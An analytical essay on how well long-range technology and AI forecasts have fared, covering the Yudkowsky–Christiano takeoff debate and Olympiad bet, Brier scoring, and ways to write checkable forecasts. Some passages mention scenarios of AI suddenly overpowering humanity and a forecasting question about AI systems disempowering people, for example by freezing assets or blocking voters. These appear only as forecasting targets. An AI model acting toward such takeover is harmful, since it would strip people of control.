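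The forecast of 2054 is the only failure here with a horizon of decades, and it could fail this early only because the predicted date was too late. If a forecast says something will take thirty years, an early arrival can prove it wrong at any time, but it takes about thirty years to learn that it was right or too optimistic. The long-range forecasts that can be graded early will therefore mostly be ones that underestimated progress. Researchers in the 2023 survey also predicted that a machine able to install the electrical wiring in a new home was 17 years away. Unless someone builds one sooner, nobody will know until about 2040 whether that forecast was also too cautious.

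## Yudkowsky and Christiano's search for a prediction to bet on

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher formerly at OpenAI, had very different expectations of how abruptly AI would transform the world. In late 2021 they looked for a measurable event, due within a few years, to which they assigned different odds because of this disagreement. They found one after arguing on and off from September to November.

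### Gradual or sudden

In 2018, Christiano had forecast that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Output now doubles about every 25 years. Doubling in four years would take average growth of 19% a year, and doubling in one year would take 100%. Christiano reasoned that anyone who can build a very powerful AI could have built a slightly weaker one a little earlier, and that the weaker one would already be worth a lot of money. Companies competing for that money would leave few large gaps in capability between one AI and the next. Scott Alexander's summary of the debate, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), reports that Christiano still gave a fast transition about a one-in-three chance.

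Yudkowsky expected the economy to grow at ordinary rates until an AI suddenly became able to overpower humanity. He compared self-improving AI to a nuclear pile, in which each generation of neutrons produces the next. If each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average, a million neutrons dwindle to about 45 after 10,000 generations, but if each produces 1.001, they grow to about 22 billion. He also pointed to chimpanzees, whose brains are much like ours but who have nothing close to a tenth of our technology. He doubted that weaker AI would show up in economic statistics, because regulators would hold back products such as self-driving cars.

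Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for technology, so a large improvement could lie unused for a long time. He argued that AI companies select for usefulness directly and would find such an improvement early. He added that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. Yudkowsky agreed about the order, but thought the gap might be a month or even an hour.

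### Why most candidates failed

Yudkowsky had written that people who expected gradual progress kept being surprised by events such as AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Christiano said that AlphaGo had not surprised him much. He complained that someone who claims events have proved him right should be able to say where his future predictions will be better. Christiano offered to bet on any topic in AI, science or technology.

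Yudkowsky answered that his own story was "business as usual until the world starts to end sharply", so both of them would extend the same straight lines until late. This is a reasonable reply, since two theories can make the same predictions about everything except the end. But if the two views make the same predictions until then, past events, including AlphaGo, can't favour his view either.

Yudkowsky also suggested that Christiano publish his own forecasts for the next five years and take credit for the ones that came true. Christiano thought that most of his forecasts were too boring for that, and that he needed Yudkowsky's probabilities for the same events to compare them with. In his example, Yudkowsky gives each of five surprising events a 20% chance and Christiano gives each 5%. If none of the five happens, that outcome was 2.4 times as likely under Christiano's probabilities as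 under Yudkowsky's (0.95⁵/0.8⁵).

They discussed many candidates, including these:

| Candidate | Why it produced no bet |
|---|---|
| Almost all AI profits will come from areas that were nearly as profitable a few years earlier | Yudkowsky expected jumps in what AI could do, not necessarily in what it earned |
| The value of machine translation will grow by something nearer 2 times a year than 10 | Yudkowsky's view allowed a jump in use, but he was unsure anyone could charge much for it |
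| Self-driving cars will earn $10 billion a year before romantic chatbots earn $1 billion | Yudkowsky leaned the other way, but worried that cars in some restricted niche could reach $10 billion; neither gave odds |
| World output will double within four years before AI ends the world | Yudkowsky could win only just before the world ended |
| Someone will spend $10 trillion on training one AI model | Yudkowsky thought this fitted Christiano's view, but Christiano didn't expect it before the dangers of AI had come to a head |

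Christiano also proposed counting trend breaks, for example by taking ten quantities and asking how many would have a year with four times as much change as any year before. This was probably the best idea, because it directly measured how jumpy progress is. If they had agreed on odds for a list of AI measures, the break that Cotra and Denain found in OpenAI's published pretraining losses in early 2026 might have been evidence about which of them was right.

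They couldn't agree about past jumps either. Go programs had been improving by roughly 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their wins and losses. By DeepMind's figures, its 2017 program was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 16 years instead of five, so the program was 11 years ahead of the trend. Christiano attributed at least two of those years to more computing power. During the conversation he raised his estimate of the lead from about five years to about ten, but he still thought the first program to beat the best humans had arrived only slightly early. Yudkowsky suspected somebody had chosen the scale afterwards to make the jump look smaller, and Christiano replied that his graph of the trend dated from 2014.

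Christiano's main defence was that few people had worked on Go before DeepMind did, and that jumps become rarer as a field gets more funding. That may be true, but it also let him dismiss Go, the best example against his view.

### The terms of the Olympiad bet

Mathematics was a better subject for a bet because Yudkowsky was willing to give a probability. The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. Researchers had set a "grand challenge" to build an AI that wins a gold medal. Yudkowsky said he would not be surprised at all if the challenge was met in 2024, and Christiano put the chance of that at about 1%. A commenter then pointed out that forecasters on Metaculus gave about an 8% chance that it would be met by 2025, with a median date of 2039. Yudkowsky said his own probability was at least 16%.

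Christiano first answered with less than 4% for the end of 2025. He then looked at old problems and medal thresholds and doubled his figure. He published the terms in February 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*:

- the event: an AI built before the contest wins gold, under the challenge's time limits, in 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025
- Christiano's probability: 8%, which he also wrote as "<8%"
- Yudkowsky's probability: more than 16%, which Christiano treated as exactly 16% after emailing him
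- the stake: credibility, with no money involved

Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years, with a rule that identified the hardest problem by its position and subject. Yudkowsky gave no probability for this.

Even under these terms, the two probabilities were for different things. Yudkowsky's 16% was for the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, and he had explicitly dropped the grand challenge's requirement that the AI be open source. Christiano's 8% was for the contests themselves, the last of which took place in July.

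### What happened at the Olympiad

In 2024 a Google DeepMind system scored 28 points, one short of gold. It needed up to three days for some problems, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced scores of 35, exactly the threshold for gold, within the contest's time limits.

Neither company had released its model, and both models wrote their proofs in ordinary language, whereas the grand challenge required proofs that a computer could check. One commenter on Christiano's post thought at first that the result did not yet meet the terms, but Christiano accepted it. His acceptance also settled *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a play-money market on Manifold whose rules required only that Yudkowsky or Christiano acknowledge success. Christiano had explained on the Manifold page that the largest confusion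 was between "end of 2025" and "before the 2025 IMO", a distinction that ended up not mattering.

His other forecast did better. Both 2025 models failed on problem 6, the hardest under his rule. The 2024 system had solved that year's problem 6, which only five contestants managed, but the hardest problem under his rule that year was problem 3, which the system failed to solve.

### What the result is worth

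Bayes' rule turns the two probabilities into a change in relative odds:

odds after = odds before × 0.16/0.08 = odds before × 2

An AI winning gold should double the odds someone gives Yudkowsky's view over Christiano's. Someone who had thought the two views equally likely should now give Yudkowsky's a two-thirds chance, someone who had given it 20% should now give it 33%, and someone who had given it 1% should now give it about 2%. Doubling the odds takes one bit of evidence, the amount Christiano had promised Yudkowsky. If no AI had won gold, the odds on Christiano's view would have risen by a factor of 0.92/0.84 = 1.10, or about an eighth of a bit.

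One such bet was unlikely to settle much. If 16% was the right probability, Yudkowsky could expect to gain 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13 = 0.05 bits, so he would need about twenty independent questions like this one to gain one bit on average.

The 16% forecast was better than Christiano's 8%, but it was still poor. Its Brier score is 0.71, against 0.85 for Christiano's and 0.25 for a coin toss. Both men expected AI to fail. Other people did much better at the time. Soon after the bet became public, a commenter reported pushing the Manifold market down from 58% to 40%, because 58% seemed far too high. A commenter on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* gave 30%, and another thought most people working in deep learning would go higher than 16%.

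### Did the question test the disagreement?

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about how abruptly AI would change the world, but they bet on how soon it would pass an exam. When Christiano published the terms, he acknowledged that the question tested an intuition about a field he had never worked in. He wrote that it had little bearing on whether trends continue, because theorem proving had almost no trend to extend, or on whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had invested in theorem proving.

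In the same post, Christiano wrote that a gold medal might move his probability of an abrupt transition from 30% to 50%. That would multiply the odds by 2.3, slightly more than the bet itself does. Combined with his 8% probability of gold, this implies that he gave gold about a 13% chance if the transition was going to be abrupt and 6% if it was going to be gradual. He reasoned that gold would suggest that progress depended more on engineering effort and social factors than on gradual scaling. It's hard to see why that should change his probability so much, given his list of things the question did not test.

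Progress looks fairly gradual. An AI came within a point of gold in 2024, and better-funded general models won gold a year later. Someone who believes in smooth progress can explain this as smooth progress that was faster than expected, so the result is much better evidence about timing than about abruptness. Christiano had also said that gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, which is easier to justify. Before the result, Scott Alexander had advised readers to "update a little towards Eliezer, I guess", which seems about right.

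The exam was also a noisy measure of ability. Older kinds of software could already solve many geometry problems and some inequalities, so an AI might win gold in a year when the committee chose enough of them. A former medallist who had helped to judge another competition pointed out that in 2015 such a program might have scored 35 points without being able to attempt the hard combinatorics problem. Christiano agreed that much of his 8% came from the chance of a favourable selection in one of four contests. General language models eventually won gold, but the forecasts had partly depended on which problems the committee would set.

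### The least impressive thing AI could not do

The episode somewhat supports another of Yudkowsky's claims, that people can rarely rule out a technical advance more than about two years ahead. Christiano gave the advance a 1% chance for 2024, and it didn't happen that year. It happened in 2025, though he had given it only an 8% chance of happening by then.

In an October 2017 essay, Yudkowsky described an exchange with a panel of well-known AI researchers at a conference. Most of the panel had agreed that human-level AI was very far off. From the audience, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do in the next two years. After a silence, two panellists answered, more tentatively than they had spoken before.

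One said that a robot would not be able to put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other named Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", a program needs some knowledge of trophies and suitcases to work out that "it" is the trophy. The best systems were getting 50 to 60% right, and guessing gives about 50%. The panellist was confident that no method would reach 80 or 90% within two years.

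According to Yudkowsky, an unexpected breakthrough came a few months later, and he cited a paper that reached up to 70%. He suspected that the panellist was getting nervous. But the forecast was correct, because language models did not reach about 90% until the second half of 2019, less than a year after the two years ended. The answer about dishes was probably correct too, since no robot was doing this chore in ordinary homes by 2019, but it did not specify whether one successful laboratory demonstration would count.

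Yudkowsky took the silence as a sign that the panel's confidence about the distant future did not rest on any model of progress. His account supports this only weakly, because the panellists had a few seconds to think, in public, with Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, in the room. Yudkowsky joked that DeepMind would have built anything that wasn't difficult enough. The two people who did answer chose well, and Winograd schemas made a better test than most because they came with a score, a threshold and a deadline. But a task that looked unlikely to be solved within two years was solved in under three, which casts doubt on attempts to rule things out over decades.

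### Grading the debate of 2008

Yudkowsky has also cited his older debate with the economist Robin Hanson about "FOOM", a rapid rise in one AI's intelligence as it repeatedly improves itself. He told Christiano that events had fit his views better than Hanson's. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023) checks this claim against some 700 pages of the two men's writing and speech from 2008 to 2013. The reviewer looked for predictions on which there was now strong evidence, and asked which man's readers would have been more surprised by events. Five predictions seemed fairly easy to judge. The objections in the last column come mostly from the comments on that review.

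| Yudkowsky's side of the question | Who was closer, in the review | Objection or qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Cyc, a huge database of facts entered by hand, is not a promising route to AI | Yudkowsky | Hanson's liking for Cyc may mean he would not have expected deep learning to work at all |
| AI will come before computer copies of human brains | Yudkowsky | Both men were very unsure about dates, so this counts for little |
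| AIs will not easily exchange what they have learned | Hanson | Developers mostly train new models from scratch, and two language models can't simply pool their knowledge |
| Improvements to one AI project will not help others much | Hanson | The review may misread what Yudkowsky meant |
| Algorithms matter much more than computing power | Hanson | Algorithms have been improving very quickly too |

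The reviewer concluded from a small sample that Hanson did a little better. The margin is three to two, so changing the verdict on a single row would reverse it. The third row is the most doubtful. Other commenters defended the reviewer by citing cases where researchers merged networks by averaging their internal numbers, but this generally works only if the networks began their training together.

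On the fifth row, the reviewer seems right that Yudkowsky overrated algorithms. He had estimated that a mind about as clever as a human could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps 1996. He didn't say when anyone would achieve this, so nobody has refuted the claim, but anyone who relied on it would not have foreseen the enormous data centres of the 2020s. Hanson was not clearly right either, because better algorithms supplied nearly half of the growth in effective compute, according to the Epoch AI figures used to grade Bio Anchors. One commenter wanted to postpone judgment on most of the questions because both men had been describing a period that was still in the future.

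Other predictions were too unclear to call. Hanson had argued that AI would need the knowledge that people have built up over centuries, while Yudkowsky thought that a good enough design could do without most of it. In 2017 a DeepMind program learned Go without studying any human games, which fits Yudkowsky's view, but OpenAI trained GPT-4 on a large share of everything people have written. Neither man had given probabilities, so we can't calculate a figure like the factor of two from the Olympiad.

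Yudkowsky had also recalled arguing in the debate that simple designs would work across many fields, and that humans can design cars without a special part of the brain for it. He counted GPT-3 as a success for that view. The reviewer searched the text for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and could not find the argument. The closest match was a claim that AI with human-level ability in one demanding job could learn many others, which is about the range of an AI's abilities and not the simplicity of its design.

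## Comparing the dimensions, and criteria for a checkable forecast

The cases from the 1960s to 2026 give very uneven evidence about the five dimensions.

| Dimension | Best evidence | Typical error | When prediction worked | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Rockets and relay satellites; carbon placed by mechanical positioning in 2026 | Unknown, because nobody listed the designs before learning which ones worked | Known physics, wide margins, and only one workable design needed | One step, such as a chemical reaction, doesn't go as intended |
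| Arrival | Graded lists of inventions | From 14% to 76% of forecasts correct, partly depending on the grading rule | Information technology; projects already under way | The pace of the field changes, or nobody pays for the work |
| Cost or performance | Hindcasts on 53 technologies; the solar price forecast | A factor of 1.3 over ten years for solar panels, but 100 over seven years for DNA sequencing | Years of past prices and a fairly steady trend | A new method breaks the trend, or the measure stops tracking progress |
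| Use | Hindcasts on 120 technologies | About a factor of two | Mature technologies that had already started to spread | Growth slows early, or governments change the rules |
| Effects | Predictions from 1890–1940; forecasts of AI's effect on the economy | Larger than for the technology itself, but rarely measured | Little had changed yet, so "no change" was also right | Nobody can observe the world without the technology |

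Forecasters did best when they extended a measured trend in a product that people were already buying. They knew the starting value, and past fluctuations gave them some idea of how wrong they might be. The solar forecast had both of these advantages, which anyone predicting the first nanofactory lacked. Albright gave much the same explanation for the good results in computing.

But some long trends broke. Sequencing costs suddenly fell much faster, processor clock speeds stopped growing, and OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling seven times as fast. The earlier figures alone did not show that any of these breaks was coming. A cost forecast therefore needs a range as well as a central figure.

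The cases give conflicting evidence on whether use is easier to predict than performance. For solar panels, the price forecast was much more accurate than the extrapolation of how much energy they would supply. For AI, however, LEAP's forecasters came much closer on its use at work than on its score on hard programming problems. One likely reason is that companies change how they work one at a time, whereas a single new model can raise the best score immediately. The success with AI use is modest, though, because the period was short and the forecasters had in effect predicted no change.

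William Halal's TechCast project provides some ten-year evidence about use. It asked experts for the year in which each technology would reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries. According to Kott and Perconti, Halal reported average errors of three years in one direction and one year in the other at ten-year horizons. Errors of that size would meet the 30% rule, which most of the inventions failed. However, Halal was checking his own project, and he apparently asked experts whether a technology had reached 30% adoption rather than counting users.

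### From obstacles to requirements

Muehlhauser lists seven obstacles to learning from old long-range forecasts. Six of them suggest a requirement for new ones.

| Obstacle | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Vague wording | Terms that leave a grader nothing to ask |
| Missing or conflicting records | A named source that is likely to survive, and a fallback |
| No stated confidence | A probability or a range |
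| No baseline | A simple rival forecast, recorded at the same time |
| Weak incentives for accuracy | A scheduled check, with a proper scoring rule |
| No way to tell why some forecasts did better | Many forecasters answering the same questions, with methods assigned at random |
| Unclear relevance to the decision at hand | None, though forecasters can choose questions that resemble the decision |

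Decision analysts check a forecast's wording with the clairvoyance test. The wording passes if someone who knew every future fact could tell whether the forecast came true without asking what the forecaster meant. Muehlhauser's list of vague forecasts includes one from 1964 that "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases would be available in 2000. A clairvoyant would know every vaccine on sale in 2000, but would still have to ask whether the forecaster meant one vaccine against everything or widely available vaccines against the main diseases.

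Gordon and Helmer, the RAND researchers who collected that forecast, had seen a median answer change as they made a question more precise. They asked a panel when "personality control drugs" would be in widespread use, and the median answer was 2050. In the next round they specified non-narcotic drugs in socially accepted use, and the median moved to 2000. They then excluded alcohol and described the purpose more exactly, and it moved to 1983. The wording can't explain the whole 67-year shift, because the experts also read other panellists' reasons between rounds and the membership of the panel changed. Gordon and Helmer could only conjecture that the more precise questions had brought the answers closer together, and they were even less sure what had moved the median.

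A forecast can pass the clairvoyance test and still be hard to grade. In 1967 someone predicted that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and older by 2000. This passes the test, but Mullins's team found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted people from the age of 15. The forecaster could have avoided the problem by specifying which census table to use and what to do if its age groups changed.

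Stating a probability also keeps readers from misunderstanding how likely the forecaster thinks an event is. According to an account cited by Open Philanthropy, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the American plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs in 1961 had a "fair chance" of success. The man who wrote those words later said he had meant odds of three to one against, but Kennedy apparently took them as encouragement.

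Probabilities can also get lost when people copy a forecast. Each member of the RAND panel gave the probability that reliable weather forecasts would arrive in each of several periods. Gordon and Helmer used these answers to work out the year by which each expert thought the chance would reach 50%. The median was 1975, and the middle half of the experts' years ran from 1972 to 1988. Muehlhauser quotes a version from Mullins's spreadsheet in which such forecasts "will be in use between 1972 and 1988". This wording presents the spread of opinion as a deadline, although a quarter of the experts had thought the event more likely than not to come after 1988.

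Muehlhauser suggests extending the past trend as a baseline or, where there is no trend, polling broadly educated people at the time of the forecast, because nobody can find out in 2050 what such people expected in 2026. Random guessing also provides a baseline for questions with a fixed set of answers. If a country's defence spending can rise, fall or stay about the same, a random guess will be right a third of the time.

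Incentives are harder to arrange. In *Edge Master Class 2015* (Tetlock, 2015), the psychologist Philip Tetlock discusses the forecasting tournaments he helped to run for American intelligence agencies, and several guests question the incentives. The political scientist Robert Axelrod points out that an analyst who claims 100% certainty and is right gains more standing than one who said 95%. The Brier score does little to discourage this. For someone who believes that the true chance is 95%, stating 95% gives an expected score of 0.0475, and stating 100% gives 0.05, which is worse by only 0.0025. An ambitious analyst might accept that penalty. Some proper scoring rules are much harsher. A score of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability given to what happened, is infinite for anyone who was certain and wrong.

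A scoring rule has little effect unless someone calculates the score. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, the organisers and funders of even the most prominent long-range studies never checked the results. A forecaster may retire or die before a thirty-year forecast can be graded, so someone has to set aside money for the grading when the forecast is made.

Comparing forecasters is simplest when they all answer the same questions. Otherwise, one may have a better Brier score only because their questions were easier. For forecasters who choose their own questions, researchers have proposed item response theory, a statistical method used for exams, which estimates each question's difficulty and each person's skill together. Muehlhauser mentions the proposal but has not evaluated it. Finding out why some forecasters do better requires an experiment. In Tetlock's tournament, about an hour of training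 improved people's probability judgements by roughly 10% over the following year. The organisers assigned the training at random, so they could rule out that better forecasters had chosen to take it.

### Deciding what counts as success

A forecaster who predicts an invention also has to specify how finished it must be for the forecast to count as correct. Kott and Perconti recommend using technology readiness levels, a scale that NASA developed and the Pentagon adopted. Their main standard for the military forecasts is a complete system that has passed its tests, which corresponds to level 8. Level 9 also requires success in real missions.

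The standard is easier to check than a technology's adoption or impact, because a grader needs to find only one working system. But it doesn't specify what has to work. Kott and Perconti distinguish a component, a complete system and the capability that the system gives its user. A battery that stores twice as much energy is a component, a lorry that runs on it is a system, and delivering freight across a continent without diesel is a capability. A forecast of "electric freight by 2040" could refer to any of the three, which might arrive decades apart.

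The grading standard can change measured accuracy a good deal, even when the forecasts and graders stay the same. The 81 military forecasts score 76% on average. Counting every forecast that was at least half true as a success gives 81%. Kott and Perconti also counted forecasts that had pointed to a field where research had advanced and was still active, which gives 89%. That last standard is too lenient to be useful, because it would count a 1970 forecast of commercial fusion power by 2000 as a success.

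When no technical standard fits, a named judge can decide whether a forecast came true. Open Philanthropy suggests giving the judge notes on what the forecaster had in mind, with examples that would and would not count. The judge could also rate accuracy on a scale instead of answering yes or no. This makes almost any forecast checkable, but it is often too expensive. For a forecast decades ahead, naming an office, such as the head of a national academy, is safer than naming a person.

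### Repairing a forecast from 1964

The RAND panel also considered "a central data storage facility with wide access for general or specialized information retrieval". Muehlhauser's version of the forecast has it in use between 1971 and 1991. He points out that "wide access" could mean thousands, millions or billions of users, and that the forecast would come true in a different decade under each reading.

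One way to make the forecast more precise is to require a million users in a year. But that excludes the databases that lawyers and researchers searched in the 1970s, which may have been exactly what some of the experts expected. The word "central" also needs a definition, and the natural one is that a single organisation runs the service. But that definition excludes the World Wide Web, which eventually gave billions of people access to stored information, because its pages are on computers that belong to millions of different owners.

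The resulting forecast is still ambiguous. By the end of the 1970s, some cash machines could show customers a balance held on the bank's central computer, and a clairvoyant would have to ask whether that counted as information retrieval. The forecast therefore has to exclude people looking up their own accounts.

The dates need probabilities. Gordon and Helmer list the panel's items in order of median date, and the data store comes after reliable weather forecasts (1975) and before the personality drugs (1983). An even chance by the end of 1980 is therefore close to the panel's view. The 75% for 1991 below is only an illustration, because the spread between experts doesn't reveal how confident each of them was. The repaired forecast reads:

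> By 31 December 1980, an organisation somewhere in the world will run a service that lets people search its stored records remotely through an electronic terminal, and at least one million people outside the organisation will have used it in the previous twelve months. Searches of a user's own accounts do not count. The probability is 50% by that date and 75% by 31 December 1991. The forecast will be judged against the operator's published figures. If they are missing or disputed, the Librarian of Congress at the time will rule within a year. One hundred university graduates will answer the same question in 1964, and the organisers will publish both groups' Brier scores in 1981 and 1992.

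| Change | What it settles | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| One million users | "Wide access" | Leaves out smaller professional services |
| One organisation | "Central" | Leaves out the web |
| Remote search of stored records | "Information retrieval" | Lets in trivial services |
| No personal accounts | Cash machines | A longer question, with perhaps more exceptions to come |
| Probabilities for two dates | How confident the panel was | Work for the experts, who can now get a bad score |
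| Published figures and a judge | Who decides | Reliance on the operator's honesty and the judge's cooperation |
| A poll of graduates | How surprising the forecast was | A second survey, and staff to do the scoring decades later |

No service seems to have met these terms by 1980, but one had by 1991. France's telephone company had given out millions of small terminals, called Minitels, on which people could search a national telephone directory, and this was enough to make the repaired forecast true. Someone in 1964 who wanted to know whether computers would change how people find information would have learned something from knowing this, but much less than the panel's vague sentence seemed to offer.

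### What is easy to measure and what matters

Tetlock describes this as a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Policymakers want to know whether the eurozone is stable, but a tournament's organisers can only ask about something like the yield on Spanish government bonds, from which policymakers can learn little about the eurozone. Open Philanthropy had the same problem. Muehlhauser writes that most of its staff's forecasts about grants were imprecise because the factors that mattered most were nearly impossible, or far too much work, to define.

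Pretraining loss and the number of carbon atoms placed on silicon have the same weakness as bond yields. Exact numbers also attract attention that a vaguer but more important question may deserve.

Tetlock's remedy is to ask a cluster of short-range questions that bear on one large question. To learn whether China is becoming more aggressive, a tournament could ask about its defence spending, clashes with Japan over disputed islands, fishing rights in the South China Sea and sales of drones. Each side of a debate gives a probability for each outcome before the answers are known. The results then favour one side by a calculable amount, as in the Olympiad bet between Yudkowsky and Christiano.

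Suppose a large question has a 10% chance of a yes, and an indicator has a 50% chance of happening. If the indicator happens, the chance of a yes rises to 15%, and if not, it falls to 5%. That is a strong indicator, but it improves the expected Brier score only from 0.09 to 0.0875, less than 3% of the way to certainty. If five such indicators all happen, and they are independent once the answer to the large question is fixed, the chance of a yes rises to about 53%. If they all have the same cause, the last four add nothing and the chance stays at 15%. The questions in a cluster therefore need to measure different things.

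Margaret Levi, a political scientist in Tetlock's audience, objected that separate incidents might not form a pattern. China might have had a particular reason for each, and they need not lead to an aggressive decision on something big. Tetlock agreed that the incidents don't prove such a decision will follow, and claimed only that they should shift the probabilities. His answer is fair, but someone still has to decide how much each incident should shift them.

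McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this in *Conditional Trees*. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about which events would most change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their own estimate of that chance. Among questions to be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites.

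Even so, the best of the new questions, which asked about an event by 2050, would resolve only about 6% of the forecasters' uncertainty, compared with 0.3% for the best of the popular ones. The study also measured how much people expected to change their minds, not how much they should. The sample was small, and participants made some estimates in under a minute. McCaslin and colleagues say the method's main limitation is the amount of labour it requires.

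One of their questions turns experts' worry that AI systems might take power from people into something measurable. It asks whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country will do any of several things, such as freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year or keeping at least 5% of voting-age citizens from voting in a national election. Someone could check each of these, but people might lose power gradually without any country crossing a threshold. Sempere (2023) observes in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* that combining questions into an index captures a fuzzy idea better than any single question does, but that "disempowering humanity" remains very ambiguous. A set of similar questions also costs more and can be dull to forecast.

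Forecasts can also become more relevant by being conditional on a decision. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how AI's progress would differ under different policies, because officials can't tell from a bare probability whether anything they do would change it. But many of these forecasts will never be scored, because if a government chooses one of two policies, nobody can check what forecasters predicted for the other.

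### Is the question too general?

A commenter on Muehlhauser's article objected that people keep asking whether long-range forecasting is feasible as if one yes-or-no answer covered every question. Astronomers can already predict the path of the August 2045 solar eclipse, but nobody can predict next week's lottery numbers. The average predictability across questions would depend entirely on which questions someone included.

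Another commenter replied that people care about only a small part of the possible questions, and could learn how predictable those are by having well-calibrated forecasters answer them. This seems right, and it favours narrow classes of question, such as the price in ten years of products that have already been on sale for ten. "Technology" is too broad a class, since it includes both solar panels and human hibernation.

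Within one kind of question, accuracy can decline gradually as the horizon lengthens, rather than collapse at some point. An earlier study by Tetlock asked experts about politics and economics in about sixty countries. Figures that Open Philanthropy takes from it imply that the experts' probabilities were off by about 15 percentage points for forecasts one or two years ahead, and 16 for those mostly three to five years ahead. The share of the variation in outcomes that they predicted fell from about 16% to 13%. Accuracy at a given horizon also depends on who is forecasting. In the later tournament, superforecasters did about as well 400 days ahead as ordinary participants did 80 days ahead.

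None of these figures reaches ten years, and none is about technology.

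## What a missing or failed prediction says about an expert

An engineer tells an audience that a new technology will transform the economy within thirty years. Someone asks for one measurable thing that will have changed by then, and the engineer can't name any. Yudkowsky took a similar silence as evidence against the AI researchers he questioned in 2017. The argument behind that judgement runs as follows:

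1. Someone who understands a technology's future expects something measurable to happen.
2. This expert can't name anything measurable that they expect.
3. So this expert probably doesn't understand the technology's future, and deserves less trust about it.

A listener can test the second step by asking. The first has exceptions, and the more common they are, the less the silence shows.

### Why an informed expert might have nothing to name

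An outcome can be easier to predict than the steps that lead to it. Anyone can predict that a chess master will beat a beginner, but hardly anyone can predict the master's twentieth move. Similarly, an expert may feel sure that machines will outperform people at most work without knowing which jobs will be automated first.

In chess, though, the predicted outcome can be checked the same evening. Confidence that the master will win also rests on thousands of games in which masters have beaten beginners, and no such record exists for a technology that nobody has built. A spectator who can't predict a single move can still make coarser predictions about the course of the game, such as that the beginner will probably have lost a piece by move twenty.

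Rival theories may also make the same predictions until late, as Yudkowsky replied when Christiano asked him for predictions. This explains why an expert can't name an early event that would favor their theory over the others, but not why they can't name any checkable event. They could still state the predictions that the theories share, and lose credibility if those failed. If the shared predictions came true, listeners would have no new reason to prefer this expert's theory, but that is a weaker criticism than calling the expert ignorant.

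Finding a good measure is also hard work. Muehlhauser writes that turning an imprecise expectation into a precise forecast can take substantial skill and effort, and suggests getting help from specialists, such as the team that writes questions for the forecasting company Good Judgment. Yudkowsky's panel had only a few seconds to answer. But the listener can do much of this work by writing the questions and asking only for probabilities. An expert who finds the future too uncertain for a single figure can give a wide range, as Farmer and Lafond did for solar panels. Experts have little excuse if they've had a week with a list of well-written questions and still won't give a range for any of them.

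### How much the silence should count

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that an expert is informed about a technology's future, and that, when asked, 60% of informed experts and 30% of uninformed ones name a checkable forecast. Out of 100 experts of each kind, 40 informed and 70 uninformed ones don't name a forecast, so an expert who doesn't name one has a 40/110, or 36%, chance of being informed. Of the 90 who name a forecast, 60 are informed, so an expert who names one has a 67% chance of being informed.

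Nobody has measured these rates, and the result depends heavily on them.

| Informed experts who name a forecast | Uninformed experts who name one | Chance of being informed, if silent | Chance of being informed, if they name one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 36% | 67% |
| 95% | 30% | 7% | 76% |
| 20% | 10% | 47% | 67% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 60% | 64% | 33% |

A missing prediction is strong evidence that an expert is uninformed only if nearly every informed expert would have made one. In a young field with no agreed measures, few experts, informed or not, can name a forecast, so the third row of the table is closer to the truth. The second row may be closer for an expert who has had time and help to produce a forecast.

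In the last row, silence counts in the expert's favour. This could happen if people who understand a subject stay silent because they see how much could go wrong, while people who don't understand it readily give dates. The listener's starting opinion also matters. Someone who was 90% sure of the expert, perhaps because of the expert's earlier work, should still be 84% sure after the silence in the first row.

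The same arithmetic applies to a forecast that fails. Before the outcome is known, an expert who makes a forecast has a 67% chance of being informed, or odds of 2 to 1. Suppose informed experts' forecasts come true 60% of the time and uninformed experts' 40%. A failure then multiplies the odds by 0.4/0.6, which lowers the chance to 57%, still far above the 36% for an expert who made no forecast. A failure would lower the chance to 36% only if the two groups differed much more in accuracy. For example, if informed experts were right 80% of the time and uninformed experts 30%, a failure would multiply the odds by 0.2/0.7, which gives 36%.

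Audiences often remember a failed forecast and forget the experts who never made one, so cautious experts learn to say nothing that anyone can check. A failed forecast should count less against an expert who gave the event only a 60% chance.

### Can anyone become an expert on the distant future?

These calculations assume that some people are informed. Armstrong and colleagues argue that the quality of expert judgement depends mainly on the task. They cite the psychologist James Shanteau, who found that experts do well when what they judge stays the same, the task repeats and they can break the problem into parts. Armstrong and colleagues put particular weight on feedback, preferably immediate. Expert performance "drops precipitously" when feedback is absent or long delayed.

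A meteorologist who forecasts the next day's weather every day for thirty years gets nearly 11,000 chances to learn from a mistake, while someone who forecasts technology thirty years ahead may get only one, near the end of their career. Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive do badly on almost every item in the list. The only item clearly in their favour is that people expect and tolerate errors.

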